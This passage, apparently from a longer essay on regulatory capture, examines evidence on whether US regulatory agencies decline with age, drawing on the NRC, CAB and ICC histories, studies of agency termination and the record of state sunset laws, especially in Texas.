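The case also has weaknesses as support for the political-cycles model. Weingast modelled legislators and largely left out the president, but Nixon requested one of the reports and chose the chairmen. By Weingast's own account, Nixon later fired one chairman, Miles Kirkpatrick, for leading a vigorous agency. The available figures also did not separate Robinson-Patman cases from other antitrust cases over time, and Weingast conceded that some of the new money might have gone into protecting small firms more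 actively.

### Two new agencies and two harder cases

The Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration were only a few years old, so they provided little evidence about ageing, but they could be used to test whether new agencies serve industry from the start. However, both dealt with organised groups on each side, which made the budget test less clear.

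Congress held growth in the product safety commission's budget for analysis to 1% a year, as the cartel-by-design thesis implies. Weingast argued that the figure also fitted his model, because consumer groups were organised well enough to take part, so a weak commission would have to rely on them as well as on producers. If he was right, the figure is not evidence for one theory over the other.

His other evidence showed that producers had an advantage. By July 1976 the commission had granted six of the 16 petitions from industry and three of the 11 from consumer groups. The law also required it to invite outsiders to write its safety standards. For swimming-pool slides, the commissioners unanimously preferred a bid of $166,450 from a consumer league and a standards society to the trade association's bid. The talks broke down after these two groups insisted that the commission cover all their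 costs. The trade association then did the work with a contribution of only $14,175, terms on which few consumer groups could afford to compete.

Organised consumers could still win. American bicycle makers drafted safety standards that included design rules meant to limit imports, and the commission proposed the standards without noticing this. After cyclists protested, the commission sent them back for further study. The episode fits Sabatier's argument about watchful constituencies, although most products don't have organised users like cycling clubs.

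Workers were the organised beneficiaries of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Enforcement took 81% of the agency's budget in 1975 and standards development 5%. It produced four new safety standards in its first four years. Its inspectors cited mostly obvious violations, and 22 of its roughly 4,400 standards accounted for 42% of all violations in fiscal 1973. Weingast and two colleagues had earlier calculated that most employers would save money by ignoring the rules and paying any fines. Weingast interpreted this record as a compromise in which labour got its agency and Congress limited the harm to business.

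The nuclear regulators are the weakest of Weingast's successes. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress divided in 1974, had promoted the industry from the beginning, so the case could not test whether agencies decline from early vigour. Environmental groups began to oppose new plants in the late 1960s. In 1971 a court ruled that every new plant needed an environmental impact statement, and reactor orders later fell from 36 in 1973 to one in 1976. Congress could have exempted plants from the ruling or revived its subsidies. Weingast took its failure to do either as a sign that Congress no longer served only the industry.

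Inaction is hard to interpret, though, and the budget is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Congress raised spending on licensing, which helped plants get approval, by 45% a year against a request for 32%, but gave safety and design standards less than requested. Weingast had no comparable figures from before 1972, so he couldn't check whether Congress had helped the industry more before the environmentalists arrived, which was the comparison he most needed.

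The Food and Drug Administration's budget best matched his model. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Medical evaluation rose from 5% of the agency's budget that year to 19% in 1968. But economists who studied the law found that it had reduced the supply of new drugs, and concluded that consumers were worse off. Drug companies did not appear to have gained either. Weingast counted the case as evidence against all three theories.

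He may have been too hard on his own model here. Some of those economists had ignored the benefit of keeping unsafe drugs off the market, and he thought most of the studies had methodological problems. He also suggested that Congress might have meant to help consumers but misjudged the effect. But if budgets reveal only what Congress intended, the other four cases look weaker. He could compare the Food and Drug Administration's budget with research on what happened to consumers, but he had no equally thorough research on the other four agencies. He said the economic effects of each agency's decisions needed deeper study.

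### Following agencies through their lives

Weingast chose new or recently revived agencies because Congress sets the base for an agency's later budget growth when the agency is created or revived. This choice was sensible for studying budgets, but it made reversals easy to find. His cases can show that an old agency sometimes recovers, but not how often that happens. He also did not trace any agency's budget from youth to old age.

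Zellner had already tried the opposite approach, following a single regulator, Virginia's State Corporation Commission, for about seventy years. Reformers created the commission at the start of the twentieth century to control the railroads and get them out of politics. Zellner tested Bernstein's theory against several others with data going back to 1903. He had reservations about all of them, but found that Stigler's theory and an older, traditional account of why commissions fail fitted best. One state commission is a narrow basis for a general claim, though the long record gave any effects of ageing time to appear.

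Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, extended this approach to eight agencies, examining each one's political support, relations with the regulated industry, and rigidity over its entire lifetime. Bernstein's theory predicted that support would fall with age and that capture and rigidity would increase. The agencies did not necessarily lose support as they aged, and they became neither more captured nor more rigid. The finding on rigidity also counts against Downs.

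This is the most direct of the early tests, but it covers only eight agencies, so one or two unusual histories can change the overall picture. Its measures are also indirect, because an agency can lose political support for being strict, and close relations with an industry may reflect shared interests, as in Bernstein's example of vaccine licensing. In the late 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to study agencies' decisions more directly. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he sent students to find out how agencies set goals, settled conflicts and enforced policy, partly to test a capture theory that he thought misguided.

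An agency's age is also difficult to separate from the period in which Congress founded it. In 1978 the oldest American regulators mostly supervised prices and competition in particular industries. Many of the youngest came out of the consumer and environmental movements and dealt with safety or pollution across many industries. Anyone comparing old agencies with young ones was therefore also comparing two kinds of law.

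Meier and Plumlee reduced that problem by following each agency over time. But if the consumer movement made most regulators stricter around 1970, it could have hidden a decline caused by age. Comparing agencies of different ages would help reveal that decline, but eight agencies allow few such comparisons.

The lack of an overall trend could also hide real cycles. An agency that declined for thirty years and then recovered might look no more captured at sixty than when it was created. Weingast would expect such histories, but so would a defender of Bernstein who believes that new laws restore old agencies. To test that version of the life-cycle theory, researchers would have to count the years since an agency's last major statute instead of the years since its creation. The 1978 results are the strongest evidence against the simpler claim that capture increases with an agency's age. If nearly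 every agency declined as it aged, the pattern should have been visible even in a sample of eight agencies.

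## 1974 to 1995: old agencies split and abolished

Between 1974 and 1995 Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission and abolished both the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission. Critics had long accused all three of serving their industries. Such redesign changes an agency's mandate, powers or place in government, and abolition is its extreme form. Bernstein's theory implies that an old agency will keep protecting its industry until outsiders force it to change, and that a new agency backed by a new law will start out energetic.

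### One agency to promote and regulate nuclear power

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By 1971 these duties openly conflicted. A reactor's emergency cooling system should flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. Researchers in Idaho had just tested this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, and about 90% of the emergency water had escaped through the break without reaching the core. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes in its official history that the model differed greatly from a working reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. But the commission tried to keep the result from the public and withheld it even from the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear power.

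The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model also hides its findings from the legislature, but it does so because a firm rewards it. The commission needed no such reward. It had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. Bad news about safety threatened that programme. The commission could also be strict. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, despite protests from the industry.

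The commission tried to reform itself before Congress acted. James Schlesinger, whom Nixon appointed chairman in 1971, accepted the court ruling that required environmental reviews of new plants. That October he told industry groups not to expect the commission to fight their political battles, because its role was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest". According to the NRC, his efforts to restore the commission's credibility had mixed results at best. Hearings on emergency cooling lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the commission's own experts.

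Critics said that letting one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power was like letting a fox guard a henhouse. The NRC notes that supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate the two jobs. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing plants, presumably to speed up licensing. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the resulting law to October 11, 1974. The law gave research and development to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC, which opened in January 1975, took over licensing and safety rules.

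The NRC continued the licensing and rulemaking that the old commission's regulatory staff had done for two decades. Four of its first five commissioners had experience at the old agency, according to Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*. The main change was that the NRC made the final decisions on safety. Previously, commissioners who were also responsible for developing nuclear power could overrule the safety staff.

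### Verdicts on the new regulator

In March 1979, when the NRC was four years old, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to make safety its main concern. It quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission judged that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes".

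Some of the evidence points to industry influence. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents, but opposition from the industry's trade association delayed them. The lack of a full range of temperature readings added to the confusion during the accident at Three Mile Island. Other failures look more like bad management. In 1978 an inspector spent about five months trying to interest the agency in an incident at another plant, where operators had interrupted emergency cooling. He reached two commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island operators cut the flow of emergency water to a trickle.

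These findings fit the life-cycle theory poorly because the NRC should still have been in its crusading youth. A defender of the theory could count the agency's age from 1954, since it inherited its work and many of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. But that would mean the 1974 law did not restart the cycle, which would count against Bernstein's account of renewal.

Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported that it had made substantial changes, but others disagreed. In *NRC coziness with industry*, the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations (1988) accused the agency of failing to keep the industry at arm's length. *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the subcommittee's three Democrats adopted the report over the votes of its two Republicans and that it contained few new disclosures. The NRC's chairman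 replied that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were shut for safety deficiencies. An industry lobbyist complained that the agency's unpredictability made life harder for utilities. In the 1990s, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had let serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

President Trump made the opposite complaint in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He wrote that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and blamed the agency's aversion to remote risks. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that safety advocates blamed cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. Complaints from both sides do not prove that a regulator has found the right balance.

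In the order, Trump told the NRC to facilitate nuclear power as well as ensure safety, citing a law Congress had passed in 2024. He also dismissed a commissioner and required White House review of draft rules. Energy Department officials joined a board that steers the agency's reform. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the department, and sometimes at their direction. Geiger found that three of the five current commissioners had worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. He cautioned that nobody has linked commissioners' backgrounds to their performance. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, says enabling nuclear power does not mean compromising on safety.

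The NRC was fifty when this happened, but its age explains little, because the pressure came from a president and, to some extent, Congress. A ten-year-old agency would have faced it too. Promotion and regulation moved closer together again without a repeal of the 1974 law.

### An airline regulator gives up control

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, decided which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge. The airlines had asked for this regulation (Stone and Landry, *Sunsetting the ICC*, 2004). By the mid-1970s the board was a standard example of a captured agency. Jordan's comparison of fares suggested that the board's protection of airlines had become more costly to passengers since the 1940s. Bernstein's theory therefore predicted that the board would defend the existing system until someone outside took its powers away.

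Instead, the board itself began to dismantle the system. President Ford made John Robson chairman in 1975, and President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to succeed him in 1977. Under both men, the board allowed more discount fares and opened routes to more airlines. It did much of this under its old statute. Congress freed air cargo from most regulation in 1977 and passenger services in 1978, and the 1978 Act set a date for closing the board.

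New chairmen changed the board's direction, a kind of recovery that should be rare under the life-cycle theory. Stigler's theory explains the change no better, because if the airlines had acquired the board for their own benefit, they had lost control of it by 1978.

The board closed on January 1, 1985. The Department of Transportation took over protecting passengers from fraud and unfair practices, while safety stayed with the Federal Aviation Administration. Kahn came to regret the abolition. In 1986 he called it largely symbolic, a way to convince the public that the government was serious about deregulation. He objected that Congress had closed the board after it had reformed, and he thought it would have managed the transition better than the department did.

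### How the Interstate Commerce Commission shrank

In the mid-1970s the Interstate Commerce Commission supervised some 18,000 transport firms, according to an article in The Federal Lawyer (2015). The commission had become an object of ridicule for protecting established carriers. The article says that a trucking firm in Omaha, tired of railroads opposing every rate it filed, invented a rate for carrying Tibetan yak fat to Chicago. Several railroads protested that they already carried yak fat and would lose business, and the commission ruled in their favour.

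A law of February 1976, meant mainly to rescue bankrupt railroads in the northeast, allowed the commission to exempt types of rail traffic from regulation. At first the commission ignored this power, as Bernstein would have expected. Then Carter began appointing commissioners who favoured deregulation. In November 1978 they let railroads negotiate contract rates with individual customers, and soon afterwards stopped regulating rail shipments of fresh fruit and vegetables. By 1979 the commission was granting 98% of trucking firms' applications to enter or expand, after decades of examining such applications closely. Stone and Landry argue that the two deregulation laws of 1980, one for railroads and one for trucks, partly confirmed what the commission had already done.

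The commissioners often overruled staff who held more traditional views, so a change of commissioners was enough to redirect an agency of more than 1,900 people. New leadership could also push the agency back towards regulation. In 1981 President Reagan, repaying the truckers' union for its support, appointed a chairman who believed in regulation. The commissioners who favoured deregulation resigned, and the chairman dismissed staff who shared their views. The chairman's plans failed largely because Reagan's other appointees outvoted him. These reversals happened within about five years, too quickly for the commission's age to explain them.

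Trucking deregulation is stronger evidence against capture than the railroad reforms. Railroads embraced contract rates, so a sceptic could say that the commission was still giving them what they wanted. But the commission opened the trucking market even though established truckers had benefited from limits on entry and their union feared that deregulation would weaken it.

The commission could not give up all its powers on its own authority. In 1984 a federal appeals court struck down part of its decision to stop regulating boxcar traffic. Courts in the 1890s, by contrast, had repeatedly reduced the commission's powers.

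With little to regulate, the commission shrank from 2,113 staff in 1976 to 699 in the 1989 fiscal year. Abolishing it took much longer. Legislators proposed closing it in 1983, and the Reagan administration tried to do so in 1986 and 1987. A proposal in 1993 failed by 15 votes in the House. Many carriers and shippers wanted to keep the commission, and members of Congress found it a useful place to send constituents' complaints. After Republicans won both houses in November 1994, President Clinton, a Democrat, also proposed phasing it out. He signed the law that ended it on December 29, 1995. The Surface Transportation Board took over the remaining railroad regulation, and many trucking functions went to the Department of Transportation.

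### Why organised industries lost

Political scientists had expected reforms like these to fail. They described regulation as an "iron triangle" of agencies, industries and members of Congress, who all benefited from keeping competition out. Consumers stood to gain from reform but were poorly organised. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications to find out why the consumers' side won.

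Derthick and Quirk gave much of the credit for deregulation to ideas. Economists agreed almost unanimously that this kind of regulation was inefficient. Liberals could use that argument to present deregulation as consumer protection, and conservatives to present it as a cut in government, while high inflation made lower prices attractive to everyone. Politicians could therefore win wider public approval by opposing a well-organised industry. The two also stressed the commissions' role. Once commissioners had begun to open markets, firms could no longer protect the old system just by blocking bills in Congress.

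Theories of capture may have helped bring this about. Altshuler describes how criticism of regulation spread from lawyers to one social science after another during the 1950s, when Huntington and Bernstein wrote. By the 1970s it had reached the general press and the politicians who chose commissioners, some of whom took office intending to prove the criticism right and end the system.

A defender of Bernstein could attribute these changes to the many crises of the 1970s, since a crisis or scandal can end an agency's old age. This fits nuclear power reasonably well, because the safety disputes preceded the split and the Three Mile Island accident prompted further changes. It fits transport less well. Stone and Landry write that the Interstate Commerce Commission was never involved in a scandal, and the rail bankruptcies that led to the 1976 law do not explain why the commission opened up trucking.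 Bernstein also expected renewal to bring an agency more powers and a bigger budget, but the two transport regulators helped to make themselves unnecessary.

Another difficulty is that the timing of crises doesn't depend on an agency's age, and a crisis doesn't determine the remedy. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) gives the example of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender whose loans became a scandal in 1950 and 1951. Both parties agreed that outsiders had influenced its lending, but Democrats, who held the presidency, wanted to reorganise it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

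### How often agencies end

Lewis tested the common belief that government agencies almost never end. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman seemed to support this belief, finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. But Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those dates. Leaving out these short-lived agencies made agencies look more durable.

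Lewis instead followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and some other bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. His article incorrectly gives 62%, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, with about one termination for every 26 of those years.

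Terminated agencies often survived in part. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, but also if it changed its name, location and function while its personnel and some of its work continued elsewhere. He did not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. His figures therefore show that American politicians often break up agencies, but not how often the government stops doing their work.

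Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency terminations. Opponents who failed to block an agency's creation may get another chance when they win Congress or the presidency. The risk to an agency should be greatest when both change hands, because abolishing an agency that has its own statute usually takes a new law. Turnover helps explain why the Interstate Commerce Commission closed in 1995, after Republicans came to power promising to cut government. The Bureau of Mines and the Office of Technology Assessment closed the same year.

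The related paper *Political Learning from Rare Events* found that an agency's risk of termination did not simply fall with age, contrary to Downs's claim. It attributes this to politicians needing time to learn about an agency before deciding to end it.

This evidence does not show that politicians single out captured agencies. Under President Eisenhower, the agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other services. The bureau had angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and a powerful farm organisation had consistently opposed it. An agency that reports honestly can also make enemies, who may use a change of government to get rid of it. Such an agency may be at greater risk than a captured one with supporters in both parties.

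### What redesign leaves in place

The Surface Transportation Board opened on January 2, 1996, with three members who had held the same positions at the Interstate Commerce Commission. It kept the Commission's building and telephone numbers, though almost half the old staff had moved to the Federal Highway Administration. *Sunsetting the ICC* reports that one member, Gus Owen, said that month that "Congress needed a trophy". When asked for a business card, he had only his old one. There was similar continuity of staff in aviation. Bernard Diederich, who wrote the article in The Federal Lawyer, worked for the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1970 to 1984 and for the Department of Transportation from 1985 to 2010.

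Such continuity is hard to avoid, because a new agency needs people who understand the industry on its first day, and most of them work for the old agency or for the firms. But these staff bring their habits and contacts with them, and if particular officials and firms have a tacit bargain, renaming the agency gives neither side a reason to end it.

A new law can change what those officials are supposed to do and who can overrule them. The 1974 split removed one motive for hiding bad news about reactors, but it did not change the industry's reasons for wanting lenient treatment. Moving an agency's work into a cabinet department, as Huntington had proposed, helps only if the president wants firm regulation.

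The most lasting changes came where Congress removed the power that the industry valued. An airline has little reason to win over officials who can no longer keep competitors off its routes. Noll observes in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* that economists have had more success when they recommended eliminating regulation than when they recommended changing its structure and procedures. But a government can do without fare controls more easily than reactor inspections. Where it still needs the power, the industry will still want to influence whoever holds it.

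## Sunset laws since 1976: agencies that expire unless renewed

If agencies decay with age, a legislature could close them before the decay sets in. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before he joined the Supreme Court in 1939, recalled urging President Franklin Roosevelt to end agencies after about ten years. In 1969 the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed fixed terms for statutes. He worried less about age than about Congress passing vague laws and leaving agencies to work out what they meant. A decade later he wrote that sunset legislation addressed "the absence of rule of law" (quoted in Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Lowi's argument, unlike Douglas's, holds even if agencies do not decay with age. Meier and Plumlee did not find such decay in the eight agencies they studied.

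Gersen traces the wider debate about expiring laws to the founding of the United States. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it forced legislators to reconsider the funding and gave the opposition a regular occasion to alert the public. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. James Madison objected that lobbying would increase whenever a law was about to expire.

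The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* credits the Colorado branch of Common Cause, a public interest group, with refining and popularising the modern sunset law after attempts at reform proved frustrating. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Alabama, Florida and Louisiana followed that year, and another 19 states, including Texas, in 1977. By 1982, 36 states had such laws.

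States with weak legislatures were especially keen on sunset laws. Daniels (1994) found in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that states slow to adopt other new policies tended to adopt sunset laws early, although the pattern was clear on only two of three indices. Daniels suggests this was probably because legislatures with professional staff could already supervise their agencies, so part-time legislatures had more to gain from a law that made agencies justify themselves.

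Senator Edmund Muskie proposed a general sunset law in the 1970s, but Congress never passed one. According to an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record, Common Cause complained that some powerful committee chairmen opposed the proposal because they were close to the agencies and interest groups concerned. If so, chairmen who could protect captured agencies were also in a position to block this remedy.

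### How Texas reviews an agency

In Texas, an agency's statute contains an expiry date, typically 12 years after its last renewal. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the review that precedes that date. The agency first reports on its own work. The commission's staff then investigate, taking confidential comments from anyone the agency affects, and publish a report on whether the state still needs the agency. The commission hears public testimony on the report and votes on its recommendations at a second meeting.

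Those recommendations go into a bill that must pass both houses and that the governor can veto. If no bill becomes law, the agency loses its legal existence, though it may take up to a year to wind up its business. Under a sunset law, an agency's supporters therefore have to pass a law to keep it, whereas an ordinary agency continues unless its opponents pass a law to abolish it.

The commission consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. Neither public member may work for, lobby for, or own more than 10% of a business regulated by an agency under review. These restrictions do not apply to the legislators, but a legislator who has served a full four-year term cannot serve the next one. The rotation gives them less time to become close to the agencies and industries they examine.

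Staff reviewing a licensing agency must ask how its rules affect competition and prices, and whether a less restrictive rule would protect the public just as well. The answers could show that the agency keeps newcomers out. Reviewers also ask how each agency, whether or not it issues licenses, could be less burdensome while still protecting the public. The commission's summary of its criteria includes no question about whether an agency is too lenient, although reviewers do ask whether it has achieved its mission and enforces its conflict-of-interest rules.

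From 1977 to September 2025, the commission reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. The state abolished 42 of them (7%) and consolidated 54 (9%). Abolition has become rare. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) reports 38 abolitions and 46 consolidations by July 2017, so the state abolished only four more in the following eight years. Reform is much more common, and the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommended changes to statutes since 2001.

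Most of an agency's work can continue even after the agency is abolished. In 2025 the Sunset Advisory Commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical functions. The legislature passed neither of the two bills that would have renewed the agency, so it ceased to exist on September 1. Another law moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery now has its own expiry date, in 2029.

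The commission itself estimates that its reviews have produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. This is weak evidence about capture, since most of the savings it projected from the 2025 session came from moving prisoners through rehabilitation programmes sooner. Its review of the state's alcohol regulator in 2018 and 2019 is more relevant. Much of the alcohol law dated from 1935, and the review led Texas to cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36.

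### What the evaluations found

The best-known evaluation is Richard Kearney's survey of the adopting states in 1988 and 1989. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, reported that reviews had ended some agencies but, more importantly, had led to numerous changes in how agencies worked. Twelve of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws, for reasons that included the money and time required, intensive lobbying by vested interests, little citizen participation, and disappointment that so few agencies had closed.

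Daniels also reports, citing Kearney, that states had terminated about 325 bodies by January 1989. Common Cause had already counted 271 by 1982, so if the counts are comparable, states did most of their closing in the first six years. Florida ended 90 agencies under its law but created 104 new ones. Some states gave up sunset reviews even though the reviews had closed agencies. Illinois had closed 50 bodies and Arkansas 28 before dropping out. Apart from Illinois, the states that dropped out had legislatures poorly equipped for intensive reviews. The weak legislatures that found sunset laws attractive were therefore also likely to struggle with the reviews.

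Later figures suggest that renewal is the normal result. In *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015), Baugus and Bose collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states and found that 21% eliminated a board or law. Ohio accounts for much of that, because it reviews large numbers of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in their combined 48 reviews.

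A single review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours of work. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Colorado's reviews, by contrast, eventually became cost-effective over five years of trial and error, according to *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (March, 1982). Even in Texas, a state senator who had served on the commission wanted to abolish it in 1993, and the governor, lieutenant governor and House speaker agreed, according to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely, 1994).

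Comparisons between states have produced conflicting results. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but that the difference could be due to chance. In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) used data from 1963 to 2021 to compare how state economies changed after adopting sunset laws with how other states' economies changed over the same period. They estimated that sunset provisions raised output per person by $14,000, or about 60%. The Archbridge Institute's summary of the research, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, gives a lower figure of 27% within ten years, with the gains tapering off after about five.

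Both estimates are implausibly large. American output per person usually grows by about 2% a year, so even the lower estimate implies that reviewing state agencies more than doubled a decade's growth. A more likely explanation is that early adopters differed from other states. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas, all major oil producers, passed their laws in 1976 or 1977, shortly before oil prices soared. The end of the boom would also explain why the gains tapered off. The Archbridge Institute acknowledges that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states.

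Quandt and Jones also compared individual states with weighted combinations of similar ones. Only Tennessee's result held up, at about $3,000 per person. Tennessee is unusual because a 1991 law makes its agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* interprets the findings as a one-time effect of "cleaning house", which would fit the early burst of closures in the 1970s and 1980s. The institute employs Quandt and campaigns for policies that restrain government.

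*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions reduced the level of regulation more effectively than other review procedures. Having fewer rules is not evidence of less capture, however, because repealing a licensing requirement may hurt the profession that used it to keep out competitors, while repealing a pollution limit helps the polluter. Figures on closures, spending and rules therefore cannot show whether sunset reviews reduce capture.

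### Bargaining over renewal

Gersen analyses what changes when a law has an expiry date. Suppose a law gives an industry a benefit of *v* every year, starting now, and the industry's discount factor is *d*. A permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *d*) today, and a law that lasts *n* years is worth *v*(1 − *dⁿ*)/(1 − *d*). With a benefit of $1 million a year and a discount factor of 0.9, the permanent law is worth $10 million and a 12-year law about $7.2 million. The industry should therefore be willing to spend less on lobbying for the temporary law. In practice the gap will be smaller, since legislators may repeal a permanent law and often renew a temporary one.

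Legislators can gain from this arrangement even though each law is worth less, because the industry has to come back to them. Gersen connects renewals to the economist Fred McChesney's work on rent extraction, the practice of politicians collecting support from firms by threatening to take something away. Temporary tax breaks are a likely example. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But renewal isn't automatic, and in 1992 Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse.

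It is unclear whether repeated renewals favour the largest interest groups. Gersen points out that lower prices may let smaller groups compete for laws they could not otherwise afford. This could make lobbying more diverse but also increase total spending on it.

Expiry dates also shift power away from the legislative committees that trade favours for lenient enforcement in Weingast's model. A renewal bill needs a vote of the full house, which Gersen expects to pull policy from the committee's preferences towards the median legislator's. This may be the strongest reason to think that a sunset clause can disrupt capture. The same reasoning implies that committees with unusual preferences will avoid writing expiry dates into their bills, so sunset clauses may be rarest in the agencies that most need them.

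Gersen adds that regular renewals should make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish a lie the next time the law comes up. But repeated dealings could also support corrupt exchanges between lobbyists and legislators, as with Tirole's secret bargains. Kysar (2011) disputes Gersen's claims about information, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

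An expiry date might weaken a side contract between a firm and its regulator by making them less likely to deal with each other later. At Texas's rate of abolition, this effect would be tiny. In the earlier example, a patient firm decides whether to return a favour at a cost of 5. A 7% chance of abolition every 12 years, spread evenly, lowers the firm's effective discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.895 and the value of future leniency from 9 to about 8.5, so the firm would still return the favour. If reviews disrupt such bargains, they probably do so by exposing the agency's decisions to outsiders.

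### Who gains if the agency lapses

Supporters of sunset laws say expiry forces a review of arrangements that everyone involved would rather leave alone. Critics say it gives a well-organised industry a scheduled chance to weaken or abolish its regulator. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether the industry wants the agency to survive.

A sunset clause can help against an agency that protects its industry from competition, but it also makes it easier to weaken an agency that restrains its industry. People who already hold licences benefit from a licensing board that keeps newcomers out of their profession. If the board is about to expire, they need a new law to keep it, and legislators can demand easier entry in return. The firms that a safety inspectorate inspects may be better off if it disappears, so it is the public that needs the new law. The firms' allies in the legislature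 can then demand weaker powers for the inspectorate in exchange for their votes.

Many state sunset laws focus on licensing and regulatory boards, so we can learn more from their record about agencies whose industries want to keep them than about safety regulators.

The federal ban on certain assault weapons shows how expiry can help the opponents of a restriction. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. It lapsed in 2004, an election year, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. The ban's opponents only had to prevent a renewal, not win a vote to repeal it.

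Even where an industry depends on its agency, reviews may abolish the wrong agencies. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and support from their constituencies can easily resist change. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, guessed in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations that legislators would have repealed anyway. If so, a review may be less likely to abolish a captured agency with powerful supporters than an obscure board without them.

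A sunset review is also more likely to challenge an industry's arrangements if the legislature has skilled staff, enough time, and reviewers from outside the committee that usually oversees the agency. The review also needs people who will speak up for the public, and Kearney's survey identified low citizen participation among the problems. A part-time legislature that has to review dozens of agencies at once will probably rely on the agencies and industries for information.

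Another risk is that when an agency must be renewed within weeks, anyone who can delay the bill can ask for concessions, even on matters unrelated to the agency. In July 2017, after the Texas legislature's regular session had ended, bills affecting several agencies under sunset review were still before lawmakers.

Gersen notes that firms may also put off costly changes before a renewal deadline if they expect the law to lapse. For example, a factory owner who thinks a safety rule has two years left may decide not to buy new equipment. Legislators could then mistake poor compliance for evidence that the rule does not work.

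Even so, Gersen favours temporary laws as the usual response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about a new danger just after it appears, when public alarm is also strongest, so their first law is more likely to contain mistakes. This argument supports revisiting young policies, whereas Douglas wanted to get rid of ageing agencies.

### Expiring rules and reviews without expiry

A legislature can also keep an agency but let its rules expire unless someone renews them. In Tennessee the legislature has to do this, while Executive Order 14270, which President Trump issued in April 2025, gave the task to the agencies themselves. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), the order required agencies to put a one-year expiry date on the regulations it covers and a limit of five years on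 new ones. Agencies may extend a rule as often as they like, by up to five years at a time, after inviting public comments on its costs and benefits.

Under such an order, an agency that has grown close to its industry can let an unwelcome rule lapse by not extending it. An overworked agency might lose good rules the same way. A law that ends whole agencies carries less of this risk, because legislators have to decide publicly whether to keep each one. But expiring rules can remove a single outdated restriction without putting the agency's other work at risk.

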